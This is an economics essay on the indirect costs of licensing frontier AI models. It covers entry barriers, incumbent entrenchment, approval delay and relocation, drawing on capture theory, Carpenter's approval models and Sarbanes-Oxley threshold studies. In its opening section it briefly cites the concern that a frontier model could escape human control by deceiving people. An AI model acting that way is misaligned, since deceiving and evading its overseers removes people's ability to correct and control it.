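# The indirect costs of licensing frontier AI: entry barriers, entrenched incumbents and delay

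## What frontier AI licensing is and which of its costs are indirect

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the leading chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. A licensing regime would forbid companies to train or release these models without a regulator's permission. Governments already require firms to get permission to sell a new medicine, fly a new type of airliner or run a nuclear reactor. The argument for treating AI the same way rests on the risk of catastrophe. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, worry about models that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that could escape human control by deceiving people. But they would license only the riskiest AI activities, and only where less strict rules look inadequate.

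Opponents reply that a licence costs more than it appears to, because budgets cover fees, staff and paperwork but leave out indirect losses. Examples include start-ups that never form, products that come out a year late and laboratories that open in another country. These losses could well be larger than the direct costs.

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND recommended licensing to the US Senate, and two pairs of senators (Elizabeth Warren with Lindsey Graham, Richard Blumenthal with Josh Hawley) proposed bodies to grant the licences. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned in response that licensing might concentrate the market in a few rich companies. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), by December 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, had suggested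 that government be able to block training or releases, and the White House adviser David Sacks had called his plan regulatory capture (an industry using its influence to steer regulation towards its own interests).

### How a licence differs from its alternatives

Under licensing, a firm must get a regulator's permission before it can lawfully train or release a product. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compared licensing with disclosure, registration and audits by who makes the decision and when. The table follows their classification and adds liability.

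| Instrument | What the firm must do | Who judges the model | Must this happen before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Show that it meets set criteria and wait for permission | The regulator | Yes |
| Registration | File information about the model with the government | The regulator, to a limited extent | Yes |
| Mandatory disclosure | Publish information about the model | No official | No |
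| Audit | Let an examiner check the model against rules or standards | The auditor | Not necessarily |
| Liability | Pay compensation if the model causes harm | A court | No |

A rule can work as a licence without being called one. American law uses the term "registration" for pesticides, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before it approves the application, so this registration works as a licence. Guha and colleagues point out that a disclosure duty can also have the effect of a licence or a ban if it becomes so expensive that only a few firms can meet it.

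Much current AI law falls short of licensing. California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Mandatory testing becomes licensing only if someone has the authority to block a model's release because of the result.

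Liability is the furthest from a licence, since it requires nothing of a firm until harm occurs. This appeals to new firms, which can start selling without waiting for approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, raises two objections. Courts would need proof of negligence, which is hard to establish for models that even their makers understand poorly. And a catastrophe could cause more damage than the company could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter the company too little.

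Regulators can require a deployment licence for wide release, as they do for drugs, and a development licence for training. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons for wanting a development licence as well: thieves can steal a model before its release, developers use models internally and on a small scale long before launch, and some models may never go on sale.

### One proposal, from permission to train to permission to release

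*Certified Safe* combines both licences in a single process, adapted mainly from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. The regulator would be a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. The process has five phases, and the firm needs the regulator's approval to move from one to the next.

In the first phase, the firm discusses its plans with the regulator and reports how much computation it intends to use. Normally, only models that will take more than 10^26 floating point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) to train move past this phase. No known model had exceeded that threshold when the proposal appeared.

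The firm then applies for a Training Authorization. It must describe the model's design and training data, give a timetable, and predict the model's capabilities at successive checkpoints (saved intermediate versions). It must also show that its safety measures work and that its data centres are secure against theft. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application, and the firm may begin training only once it has the authorisation.

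During the months of training, the regulator compares the model's measured abilities with the firm's predictions. The board can demand tighter security or halt the run if the model turns out much more capable than expected. Meanwhile, the regulator and the firm draw up the terms of the final examination. The Certification Basis, written mainly by the regulator, lists the requirements the model must meet, and the certification plan, written mainly by the firm, lists the experiments that will prove it meets them.

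Next the firm runs the experiments and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments and may add its own. If the model fails, the firm can offer more evidence, accept a narrower release or change the model, though changing it means repeating a large sample of the tests. If it passes, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets out the only conditions under which the firm may lawfully release the model. Periodic tests, incident reports and inspections follow, and the regulator may suspend or withdraw its approval.

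The requirements for aircraft are very concrete. Emergency lights, for example, must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Nobody has an equivalent list for AI, and *Certified Safe* treats writing one as perhaps the most threatening problem for its scheme. The lack of a list affects cost as well as safety, because the vaguer the requirements, the more an applicant gains from already knowing what the examiners will accept.

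The proposal treats the burden on small firms as a less serious, "shallow" challenge, because few of them train models on this scale and the government could subsidise those that do. But the number of small firms affected depends on the threshold. Training a model with the capabilities implied by the threshold cost over $150 million in 2024, and the proposal includes a projection that this will fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. If the regulator leaves the threshold unchanged, licensing will eventually cover ordinary start-ups. If it raises the threshold to spare them, it may also exempt models that are dangerous despite being cheaper to train.

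### Direct costs and four indirect ones

Direct costs are what applicants and the regulator spend on fees, staff, testing and paperwork. They can be large but are easy to find. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, slightly more than half of it from industry fees. A frontier AI regulator would need far less, since it would handle a few models a year rather than tens of thousands of products.

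Indirect costs are losses that licensing causes by changing who enters the market, what they build, when they release it or where they work. There are four main ones.

The first is a barrier to entry, a cost that new firms must bear and that established firms either do not face or can bear more easily. A start-up without revenue would have to pay for a secure data centre and months of documented tests before its first sale, while an established laboratory could pay for them from current income.

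Entrenchment is an advantage that grows once a firm is inside the licensing system. An incumbent (a firm already established in the market) might get its fourth model approved faster than a rival's first because the examiners know its methods. It might also persuade the regulator to make those methods the standard, which, unlike the faster approval, is capture. *Certified Safe* cites research on product approval in which firms with many products can expect shorter reviews and lighter demands for evidence even without capture. Subsidies for small firms would help with the entry barrier but do little about entrenchment.

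Delay is a simpler indirect cost. A finished model that could help doctors read scans would sit unused while the regulator repeated the developer's tests. Updates could be delayed too, because developers revise their models often and someone must decide which revisions need a new licence. A strict rule would hold up fixes as well as new features.

The last cost is relocation. A developer could train its next model in a country that doesn't require a license and sell access to it over the internet. Guha and colleagues expect AI licensing to be especially vulnerable to this kind of evasion, because unlicensed foreign suppliers would profit from domestic demand.

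These four costs overlap, so estimating each one separately and adding up the results would count some losses more than once. A start-up that leaves the country because approval takes too long is a case of delay, relocation and lost entry. Some of the delay also has a benefit, because a regulator will usually demand more evidence of safety than a firm would gather by itself, and that extra testing is much of the reason for having a licence. An estimate should count the time the testing takes as a cost and the accidents it prevents as a benefit.

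### The probability at which a licence pays for itself

Suppose that without licensing a catastrophe has probability p over some period. Let L be the avoided loss, meaning the harm that the world escapes if the catastrophe does not happen. Let e be the efficacy of licensing, the fraction of p that it removes, so that e lies between 0 and 1. Licensing then lowers the probability by e × p, and its expected benefit is p × e × L. Let C be the total cost of licensing, direct and indirect together, over the same period and in the same units as L. Licensing is worth having when

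p × e × L > C

and the justifying probability, at which the two sides are equal, is

p* = C / (e × L)

p* rises in proportion to C. If the true cost is double the official estimate, the catastrophe must be twice as likely before licensing is worthwhile. Counting only direct costs therefore makes p* too low, by a factor of one plus the ratio of indirect to direct costs. Calculating this factor doesn't require L or e, which nobody knows well.

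But they cancel only if the indirect costs don't change e, and some of them probably do. When developers move abroad and build equally dangerous models there, C rises and e falls, and both changes raise p*. Having fewer firms could raise or lower e. *Certified Safe* relies on a small number of applicants to keep the scrutiny thorough, whereas Stanford HAI fears that licensing would shut out people who do useful safety research.

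Critics of licensing often challenge both e and C at once. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* predicts that malicious developers will ignore the rule, and that because training costs are falling, licensing could gain a few years at most. Both predictions concern e. The essay also makes a claim about C, predicting a more concentrated market in which thousands of applications share one model and therefore its security flaws. Evidence for one kind of claim is not evidence for the other, so it helps to keep them separate.

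### Why the evidence comes from other industries

We can learn something about C from past regulation, but hardly any of that regulation concerns AI. No country has yet run a scheme like the one in *Certified Safe*. According to the Hoover Institution, the US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. The federal government intervened in a few releases that year, but it is too early to see which firms this will keep out. There are also so few frontier developers that even a real licence would produce little data for a long time.

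So the evidence has to come from banking, securities law, nuclear power, data protection and drug approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise looks to existing regulation, using the American regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power as its three models for licensing AI. Still, none of these industries is a close match. Drug approval probably exaggerates the delay, because clinical trials can take a decade, while most tests of an AI model run quickly once designed. Nuclear power probably understates relocation, because training runs, unlike nuclear plants, can move abroad.

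A more basic difficulty is that not every cost in a licensed industry is caused by the licence. Guha and colleagues support their point about entry barriers with an estimate that the median new drug costs $1.141 billion to bring to market. But a drug company would spend much of that money anyway, on finding the compound and learning whether it works. The cost of the licence is only the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the rule, and nobody can observe that counterfactual.

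Researchers can look for a good substitute. They often use a natural experiment, in which an event or a legal boundary exposes some firms to a rule but leaves similar firms exempt. Three kinds of comparison are common.

A before-and-after study compares the years before a rule with the years after it. If fewer firms start up afterwards, the cause may be the rule or a recession that began in the same year, and the method cannot separate the two.

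Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group that the rule does not affect. In a hypothetical example, new firms fall from 100 a year to 70 in a country with a new rule, and from 100 to 90 in a similar country without one. The first country lost 30 and the second lost 10, so the rule's estimated effect is a loss of 20. This removes the effect of the recession, provided that new firms would have fallen by the same number in both countries without the rule. The estimate can be wrong when firms relocate, because a firm that moves from the first country to the second lowers one count and raises the other, and so is counted twice.

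Many laws apply only to firms above a certain size, and the third comparison is between firms just above and just below that threshold. These firms should be nearly alike except for the rule, so a difference between them probably comes from the rule. But some firms will stop growing to stay under the threshold. If many cluster just below it, the comparison is unreliable, though the clustering also suggests that they find the rule expensive. Even without clustering, the result holds only for firms near the threshold. It may not apply to much larger firms, and it leaves out firms that the rule discouraged from starting.

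## Theory: how a licence can protect established firms

Economists have several explanations for why licensing tends to favour established firms, and not all of them involve lobbying. Restricting industry's access to the regulator, for example, does nothing about an advantage that comes from simple arithmetic.

### When everyone pays the same

Suppose a licence costs $50 million, whatever the size of the applicant. This is 0.1% of annual revenue for a firm with $50 billion in revenue, and 50% for a firm with $100 million. The cost could put the smaller firm out of business while hardly affecting the larger one, even though the regulator has treated them identically and neither has asked for a favour.

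The example assumes that the cost is fixed. If testing costs rose with the number of users, the small firm's disadvantage would shrink. The example also assumes that a small firm can't borrow against its future revenue. Investors who expected the firm to become very large would lend it the $50 million, and its present revenue would matter much less.

A licence keeps a firm out of the market if it makes a profitable entry unprofitable. Let V be the profit that a new firm expects before paying its set-up costs, T the cost of developing its product, and F the cost of the licence. Without licensing, the firm enters if V is greater than T, but with licensing, V must be greater than T + F. If nothing else changes, the licence keeps out only firms for which V lies between T and T + F.

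A rule can protect established firms and still be a good rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman came to think that drug approval and the American bank reforms of 2010 may improve health or safety on balance, but that large firms can bear the costs much more easily than small ones.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed when an established firm would do better to support a rule, even though it also has to pay. The model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small rivals, each too small to influence the market price. Each small firm produces until the cost of one more unit (its marginal cost) equals the price. If something raises that marginal cost, the small firms produce less, the price goes up, and the dominant firm receives more for each unit it sells. Its profit rises if the price it can charge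 for its original output increases by more than its own average cost.

The price increase depends on the size of the fringe and on how strongly buyers and small firms respond to prices. Suppose the fringe serves half the market and its supply is twice as responsive to price as demand is. Under Salop and Scheffman's formula, a rule that adds $10 to the fringe's marginal cost raises the price by $5. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $5 to its own average cost. If buyers would abandon the product at any higher price, the dominant firm gains nothing.

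This strategy is safer than selling at a loss to drive rivals out, because the dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first and it profits even if its rivals survive. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. An AI company that already ran extensive safety tests would be in a similar position if those tests became compulsory.

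A flat $50 million fee doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it can raise prices only by causing firms to leave or stay out. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, says that the earlier literature concentrated on variable costs, but that a firm can also profit by imposing fixed costs within a certain range on itself and its rivals. The cost has to be high enough to remove a competitor and low enough to leave the survivor better off.

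### Why a government would supply the protection

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the classic account of how firms obtain rules that benefit them. Stigler treated regulation as something that industries get from politicians in exchange for votes and money. He proposed that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for its benefit.

Consumers usually outnumber producers, but they lose because each has too little at stake to study the policy, let alone organise against it. The policy may cost a consumer only a few dollars a year and earn a firm millions, so the firm has a strong reason to study it and campaign for it. When there are fewer firms, it is also easier to make each of them contribute to the campaign.

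Stigler also argued that an industry with this much influence wouldn't ask for cash, because new firms would enter to collect a share of it. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. The federal airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959.

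Stigler chose these striking examples himself, and his more systematic test was less successful. He predicted that American states would license an occupation earlier if its members were numerous and concentrated in cities, and he tested this on 11 occupations. Only nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. He admitted that the results were not robust and suggested crude data as one cause. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

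Some of Stigler's own evidence also shows regulation favouring small firms over large ones, relative to their size. The smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest received 3.8%. Small firms already in an industry have votes and sympathetic politicians, which firms that don't exist yet lack, so entry control may hurt new firms while treating small incumbents rather well.

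Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a mathematical model and found a limit to what an industry can get from regulation. In the model, the regulator wants as much political support as possible. Higher prices win support from producers by raising their profits, but lose support from consumers. The regulator therefore sets the price where the support gained from another dollar of profit equals the support lost through the price rise that produces it.

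The price the regulator chooses is always below the one a monopoly would choose, as long as consumers put up any resistance. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and buyers want 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. Profit is highest at a price of $50, where it is $2,500. At $45 it is $2,475. The regulator can therefore please voters with a 10% price cut that costs the industry only 1% of its profit.

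Peltzman's model has two further implications, which are only hypotheses when applied to AI. First, politicians gain more by regulating an industry that is either highly competitive or a monopoly than one in between, because they can move the price further towards the level that wins them the most support. Frontier AI, with a handful of competing developers, looks like an in-between case, so politicians would have less to gain from regulating it. Second, growing demand makes an industry more attractive to regulate but shifts the rules in consumers' favour, because there is more to share out. If this is right, fast-growing AI companies would find it harder to keep the gains from regulation than companies in a stagnant industry would.

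### How a regulator that nobody has lobbied favours firms it knows

Stigler recommended inferring a policy's purpose from its effects. By this reasoning, if large firms do better under a rule, they probably obtained it. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed that this inference can fail. In a hypothetical world where no firm had political influence or made better products than its rivals, a drug regulator would still favour large companies.

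The regulator in the model cares about its reputation for protecting the public. If it approves a drug that harms people, the public will see the error, and a recall won't repair the damage. So the regulator treats each approval as irreversible. But patients who want the drug press the regulator to decide, so it can't wait forever.

Trial results arrive gradually, and each one reflects both the drug's true danger and chance. As they accumulate, the regulator's estimate of the danger becomes more precise. A drug whose benefits only just outweigh its estimated danger does not get approved yet, because further results might show that the estimate was too low. In simplified form, the regulator approves the drug when

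estimated danger ≤ benefit of approval − value of waiting for more information

The value of waiting is large when the regulator knows little and shrinks as it learns.

Some firms are more careful than others, and the regulator also learns how careful a firm is from each product it submits. If we set the regulator's uncertainty about an unknown firm (the variance of its estimate) at 1, that uncertainty falls to 1/2 after it has approved one of the firm's products and to 1/4 after three. If a familiar firm and an unknown one submit equally dangerous drugs with identical trial results, the regulator starts out less uncertain about the familiar firm's drug. It therefore gains less by waiting and approves that drug sooner. Large firms submit more products, so they wait less on average.

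Even a familiar firm with a worse-than-average safety record can have an advantage over an unknown one, if the record is not too bad and the approval comes early enough in the review. A regulator may prefer a firm whose faults it can estimate to one it knows nothing about.

Carpenter found a separate advantage for the first product in a market. Patients who already have a working treatment stop pressing for another. If the first drug cures 60% of patients, an equally good second drug would cure 60% of the remaining 40%, or 24% of the total. The regulator therefore has less reason to hurry and may take longer over the second drug, even if it is somewhat better. Large firms benefit if they can afford to enter new markets first. They can also survive a long review, which may ruin a start-up that has nothing else to sell.

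Capture and familiarity both lead to quicker approvals for large firms, so we need other observations to tell them apart. Carpenter proposes several, including these three.

| What to observe | Familiarity predicts | Capture predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The advantage of large firms, after allowing for how many products each has submitted before | It shrinks or disappears | It remains |
| A firm's safety reputation | It strongly affects decisions | No particular effect |
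| Where the first product gets the largest advantage | Where consumers are well organised | Where producers are well organised |

The first test allows for past submissions, which may hide some capture along with the familiarity, because a firm that has submitted twenty products has also had twenty chances to befriend officials. The test based on organised consumers is less likely to confuse the two. Both mechanisms can also operate together, and in Carpenter's model a firm's political influence increases the advantage of being first.

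Regulatory capture and the advantage of being familiar to the regulator call for different remedies. Limits on lobbying and on officials' later employment may reduce capture, but they do not reduce the familiarity advantage, because even a completely independent regulator would know some firms better than others. To reduce that advantage, the regulator needs other ways to learn about newcomers.

The model's main weakness is that it takes the flow of applications as given. Real firms would respond to the regulator, for instance by dropping products that looked unlikely to pass. Carpenter argues that considerable uncertainty would still remain, because a regulator that trusted every applicant would soon attract bad ones.

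### How a standard can enlarge a market

A licence can also help sellers, including new ones, when buyers can't judge quality for themselves. Suppose half the products in a market are good and worth $100 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth $20. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $60, the average value. If a good product costs $70 to make, its makers will leave, and only the bad products will remain. If a minimum standard removes the bad products, buyers will pay up to $100, and the makers of good products will return.

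In 1979, Leland showed that quality can deteriorate in this way in any market where sellers know more than buyers, and that licensing increases welfare in a number of these cases. Consistent with Stigler, he also warned that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. In a later paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that hidden quality is a general problem, but found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. Leland's case for licensing did not always hold under different assumptions about suppliers' costs, so hidden quality alone is not enough to justify a licence.

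A licence may also create trust by producing information. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a regulator that wants higher quality than the firm does, so the firm runs experiments it would otherwise skip. Users learn from the results. They buy more, even if the approved products are hardly any safer, and they switch more readily to better ones. This switching should help a new firm with a superior product. But a market can grow and still become more concentrated, and the model can't show whether extra trust makes up for a higher entry barrier, because its regulatory stage contains only one firm and it leaves out some of the costs of approval.

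The argument from trust seems weaker for frontier AI than for medicine. Patients want to know whether a drug will harm them. Frontier licensing is mainly meant to prevent harm to people other than the buyer, and a company choosing a coding assistant won't pay much extra for a model that refuses to help strangers make weapons. Licensing may still prevent that harm, but it would then lower the probability of catastrophe rather than increase sales.

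In *The Regulation of Entry*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002) measured the procedures, official time and official fees required before a start-up could operate legally in each of 85 countries. Countries with heavier entry regulation had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not better public or private goods. More democratic and limited governments regulated entry more lightly. Djankov and colleagues concluded that entry regulation benefits politicians and bureaucrats, whereas Stigler argued that it benefits established firms.

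This is evidence against the idea that entry rules generally serve the public, but it doesn't establish the cause. Burdensome procedures may create opportunities for bribes, or corrupt officials may create the procedures to collect bribes. Weak courts or poverty could also cause both the procedures and the corruption. Low quality might lead a government to regulate, which would hide some of the rules' benefits. The study also measured the steps needed to open any business. A licence that depends on testing a dangerous product could have quite different effects, so we can learn little from the correlation about a regulator of frontier AI.

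### Does a licence matter if training is already expensive?

David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture is about motive. Stigler's theory predicts that established developers will support a licence, as Altman and Amodei have. But someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe would support one too, so their support alone is very weak evidence of their motive.

We could learn more from the details they ask for. Following Salop and Scheffman, we can compare what a proposed rule would cost its supporter with what it would cost rivals. A company would look more like a firm raising its rivals' costs if it wanted its own tests to become the standard, or exemptions for models already on sale, and less like one if it supported shared testing facilities and help for new applicants. Stigler's theory doesn't clearly predict who would win. A few large sellers can organise easily, but so can the large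 companies that buy from them. Stigler found that licensed occupations were less often employed by businesses, which have good reason to oppose licensing.

Defenders of licensing reply that there are few firms left to exclude. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Training is very expensive and serving another user is cheap, so the largest developer has the lowest average cost. Scarce talent, data and computing power add to the barrier. They also warned that incumbents might lobby strategically to keep rivals out. (The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, receives support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon.)

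The entry condition from the start of this section shows that the defenders' reply is strong. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the most expensive models cost over $100 million to train, up from $600,000 in 2017, and that a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. With T at $1 billion and F at $50 million, the licence excludes only firms that expect to earn between $1 billion and $1.05 billion before these costs. There may well be no such firm, and one that can raise $1 billion can probably raise another $50 million.

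But the fee may be the smallest part of F. Suppose a new developer has spent $1 billion on a model and must wait six months for permission to release it. If its investors require a return of 20% a year, the wait costs about $100 million. A 10% chance that the regulator refuses, making the model worthless, adds an expected loss of another $100 million. The licence now costs $250 million, or a quarter of the training cost. An incumbent faces delays and refusals too, but it has other products to sell while it waits and a better idea of what the regulator will accept. The defenders' argument therefore works well for fees but much less well for slow or unpredictable decisions.

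It also depends on where the government sets the threshold. If the rule applies only to the frontier, T stays high and the licence remains a small addition to it. But if a fixed threshold eventually covers models that cost $1 million to train, a $50 million licence will cost fifty times as much as the training. The rule will then cover models behind the frontier, where Vipra and Korinek expected competition to be intense.

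When a licensing regime begins, the regulator has no history with any company, so Carpenter's familiarity advantage barely exists. It grows as incumbents submit more models. A company that applies in the tenth year may therefore face a much higher barrier than one that applied in the first, even if the written rules haven't changed, and early evidence from a new regime would understate this barrier. Carpenter also found that the advantage of being first in a market weakens when new products arrive quickly, so it should be smaller in AI than in medicine.

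Subsidies would do little to reduce the familiarity advantage, but they could pay for fees, testing and even interest during a delay. Politicians might well provide them, given how much the oil quotas favoured small refineries.

Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download and run, are probably the most exposed. Vipra and Korinek saw open models as a check on concentration, though one with safety risks. A developer that gives its model away may have little revenue over which to spread the cost of a licence. Its releases are also irreversible, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. In Carpenter's model, a regulator waits longer when it can't undo a mistake. The regulator could have good safety reasons for treating open models more strictly, but doing so would still remove some of the competition that keeps the largest developers' prices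 down.

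## Size-threshold studies: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and fixed compliance costs

A compliance cost that doesn't shrink with the size of the firm should burden small firms most. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on company accounts, has given researchers an unusually good chance to measure this burden because it applies in full only to companies above a certain size.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 to improve the auditing of publicly traded companies. Its most disputed provision, Section 404, concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent theft, fraud and accounting errors, such as a rule that nobody may both approve and send a payment. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls and publish a report on them. Section 404(b) requires the company to hire an outside auditor to check the controls as well.

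Neither part requires a company to improve anything. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) explain in *SOX after Ten Years* that a company could disclose serious weaknesses and leave them in place if it was willing to face investors' reaction and the risk of lawsuits.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, required larger companies to comply from November 2004. It gave companies with a public float below $75 million more time, then repeatedly extended their deadline. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors or controlling shareholders. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these smaller companies from the auditor's check, though their managers still had to write the report.

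A company with a float of $74 million should be much like one with $76 million, so if only the larger one's audit bill doubles, the rule is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

The $75 million threshold was less sharp than it appears. Until December 2005, a company that had once crossed it could become exempt again only if its float and revenue both stayed under $25 million for two consecutive years, so some companies below $75 million still had to comply. Other companies deliberately held their float down to stay under the threshold.

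### Audit fees and share values near the line

Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, used a "fuzzy" version of the comparison, which allows for some companies above the line not complying and some below it complying. Suppose that 90% of companies just above the line comply, 10% of those just below it do, and average audit fees are $80,000 higher above the line. Compliance differs by only 80 percentage points, so the rule must cost a complying company $80,000 / 0.8, or $100,000.

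Iliev estimated that Section 404 raised audit fees by 98%. The dollar amount is less certain. Gao, Ritter and Zhu (2013), in *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?*, quote his figure of $697,890 in extra audit costs for small firms in 2004. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in a draft of *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, applied his percentage to the median audit fee that companies near the size threshold had paid before the Act and got $132,000.

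Iliev also found that compliance reduced the market value of small firms on balance. Market value is a broader measure than audit fees because share prices reflect everything investors expect from a rule. It should therefore include indirect costs, such as managers' lost time, and any benefit from more trustworthy accounts. Iliev did find that companies reported their earnings more conservatively. But market value captures only the effect on shareholders, not on customers, competitors or the wider economy.

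### Companies that stayed small on purpose

An exemption for small companies gives them a reason not to grow. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, tested whether companies stayed small for this reason.

In a 2008 draft of their study, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman describe using difference-in-differences to compare companies still exempt from Section 404 with companies it already covered, all with a total market value of $150 million or less. The covered companies had little reason to hold their float down, because falling back below $75 million would not have exempted them. They measured how much the gap between the two groups had changed since 1999–2001, before the Act. They found that the Act made an exempt company 8.5 percentage points more likely to remain below $75 million. Across the whole sample, the chance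 of being below that threshold a year later was 77%.

The exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter when the SEC measured their float. Nondorf, Singer and You, in *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance*, also found that companies near the threshold temporarily reduced their market value in that quarter. Releasing bad news early does the economy very little harm, but lower investment could be a serious loss, and it would not appear in any compliance budget because these companies never paid for the audit.

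Managers may have avoided Section 404 because it would cost shareholders money, or because better controls would limit their own privileges. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman didn't try to separate these motives, and the evidence from share prices is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite two studies in which exempt companies' shares rose when the SEC announced further delays, which suggests that shareholders expected the rule to cost them money. But *To exempt or not to exempt non-accelerated filers from compliance* (Brown, Elayan and colleagues, 2016) found that share prices fell when the SEC announced a permanent exemption in November 2009. Most of the loss fell on companies that had not voluntarily hired an auditor to check their controls.

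Complying with the rule had become cheaper by then. In the first year, few auditors knew how to do the work, which pushed up their fees. The audit regulator relaxed its requirements in 2007, and Coates and Srinivasan cite an SEC survey in which most companies said the change saved them at least 25% a year. A new AI regulator would probably also begin with too few qualified examiners, so a study of its first year or two could overstate the lasting cost of testing.

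### Turning avoidance into a cost estimate

Economists call a cluster of firms just below a threshold "bunching", and they can use it to estimate what a rule costs. A company will give up something to stay below the threshold, but no more than compliance would cost. Economists therefore find the largest company that still avoids the threshold and work out what avoidance costs it, which should equal the cost of the rule.

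In *Regulatory costs of being public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) applied this method to three public float thresholds. Companies below $25 million could make simpler disclosures, those below $75 million received the Section 404 exemption and later filing deadlines, and newly listed companies below $700 million received several forms of relief under the JOBS Act of 2012. Their 2022 draft illustrates the calculation at the $75 million threshold.

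The first step is to find how far above the $75 million line the avoidance reaches. Suppose there would normally be 10 companies for every $1 million of float, and there are 200 more companies than normal below the line. The extra 200 must have come from the $20 million just above it. Companies can't hold their float at exactly $75 million, because their share prices move every day, so Ewens and colleagues compared the whole distribution of floats with and without the rule instead of looking for a spike. They concluded that a company whose float would otherwise have been about $95 million was indifferent between avoiding the rule and complying.

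The second step is to work out what avoidance costs that company. Companies near the line mostly replaced shares with debt, which costs little at first and then increasingly more as the company moves away from its best mix of the two. In simplified form,

annual cost of avoidance = c × (z − 75)² / z

where z is the float that the company would choose without the rule, in millions of dollars, and c depends on how expensive extra debt is. The results in the draft imply that c is about 0.029. A company with z = 80 can therefore avoid the rule for about $9,000 a year, while one with z = 120 would have to give up about $490,000. At z = 95 the cost is $122,000, which is the estimate of what the rule costs a company each year.

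At an interest rate of 7%, paying $122,000 a year forever equals paying $1.7 million today, or 1.8% of a $95 million float. In the published article, Ewens and colleagues estimate that the three sets of rules cost companies near the thresholds between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value. For the median public company, they estimate a total of 4.3%. This figure assumes that some companies just above a threshold wanted to stay below it but could not. Without that assumption, the estimate could be as low as 2.3%.

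An estimate based on bunching should include indirect costs as well as direct ones, since a company that avoids a rule avoids both. It is also net of the rule's benefits to the company, such as cheaper capital from investors who trust its accounts. Yet the estimate of $122,000 is slightly below the extra audit fees alone, which Ewens and colleagues put at $130,000 to $150,000 for companies of roughly this size. In surveys, similar companies reported a median total cost of $510,000. Companies may exaggerate in surveys, as Ewens and colleagues suspect, or the benefits may offset much of the cost. The estimate gives no sign of large indirect costs, though they could exist if equally large benefits offset them.

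Ewens and colleagues also disagree with Gao, Wu and Zimmerman about investment. They found no significant change in investment or in insiders' share of ownership among companies just below the thresholds. If they are right, a company that borrows more to stay under a threshold can still build a new factory. They compare companies closer to the threshold, but there are fewer of these, so their study could miss a modest fall in investment. The extra debt is also risky. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) points out that smaller firms already tend to have more debt and a higher risk of bankruptcy.

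### Why the burden can be heaviest in the middle

The cost of complying with Section 404 was only partly fixed. Ewens and colleagues estimated from SEC survey data that costs rise by about 0.46% when float rises by 1%. A company ten times larger would then pay about 2.9 times as much, or 71% less relative to its size. If the same rules apply to everyone, small companies should therefore carry the heaviest burden relative to their size.

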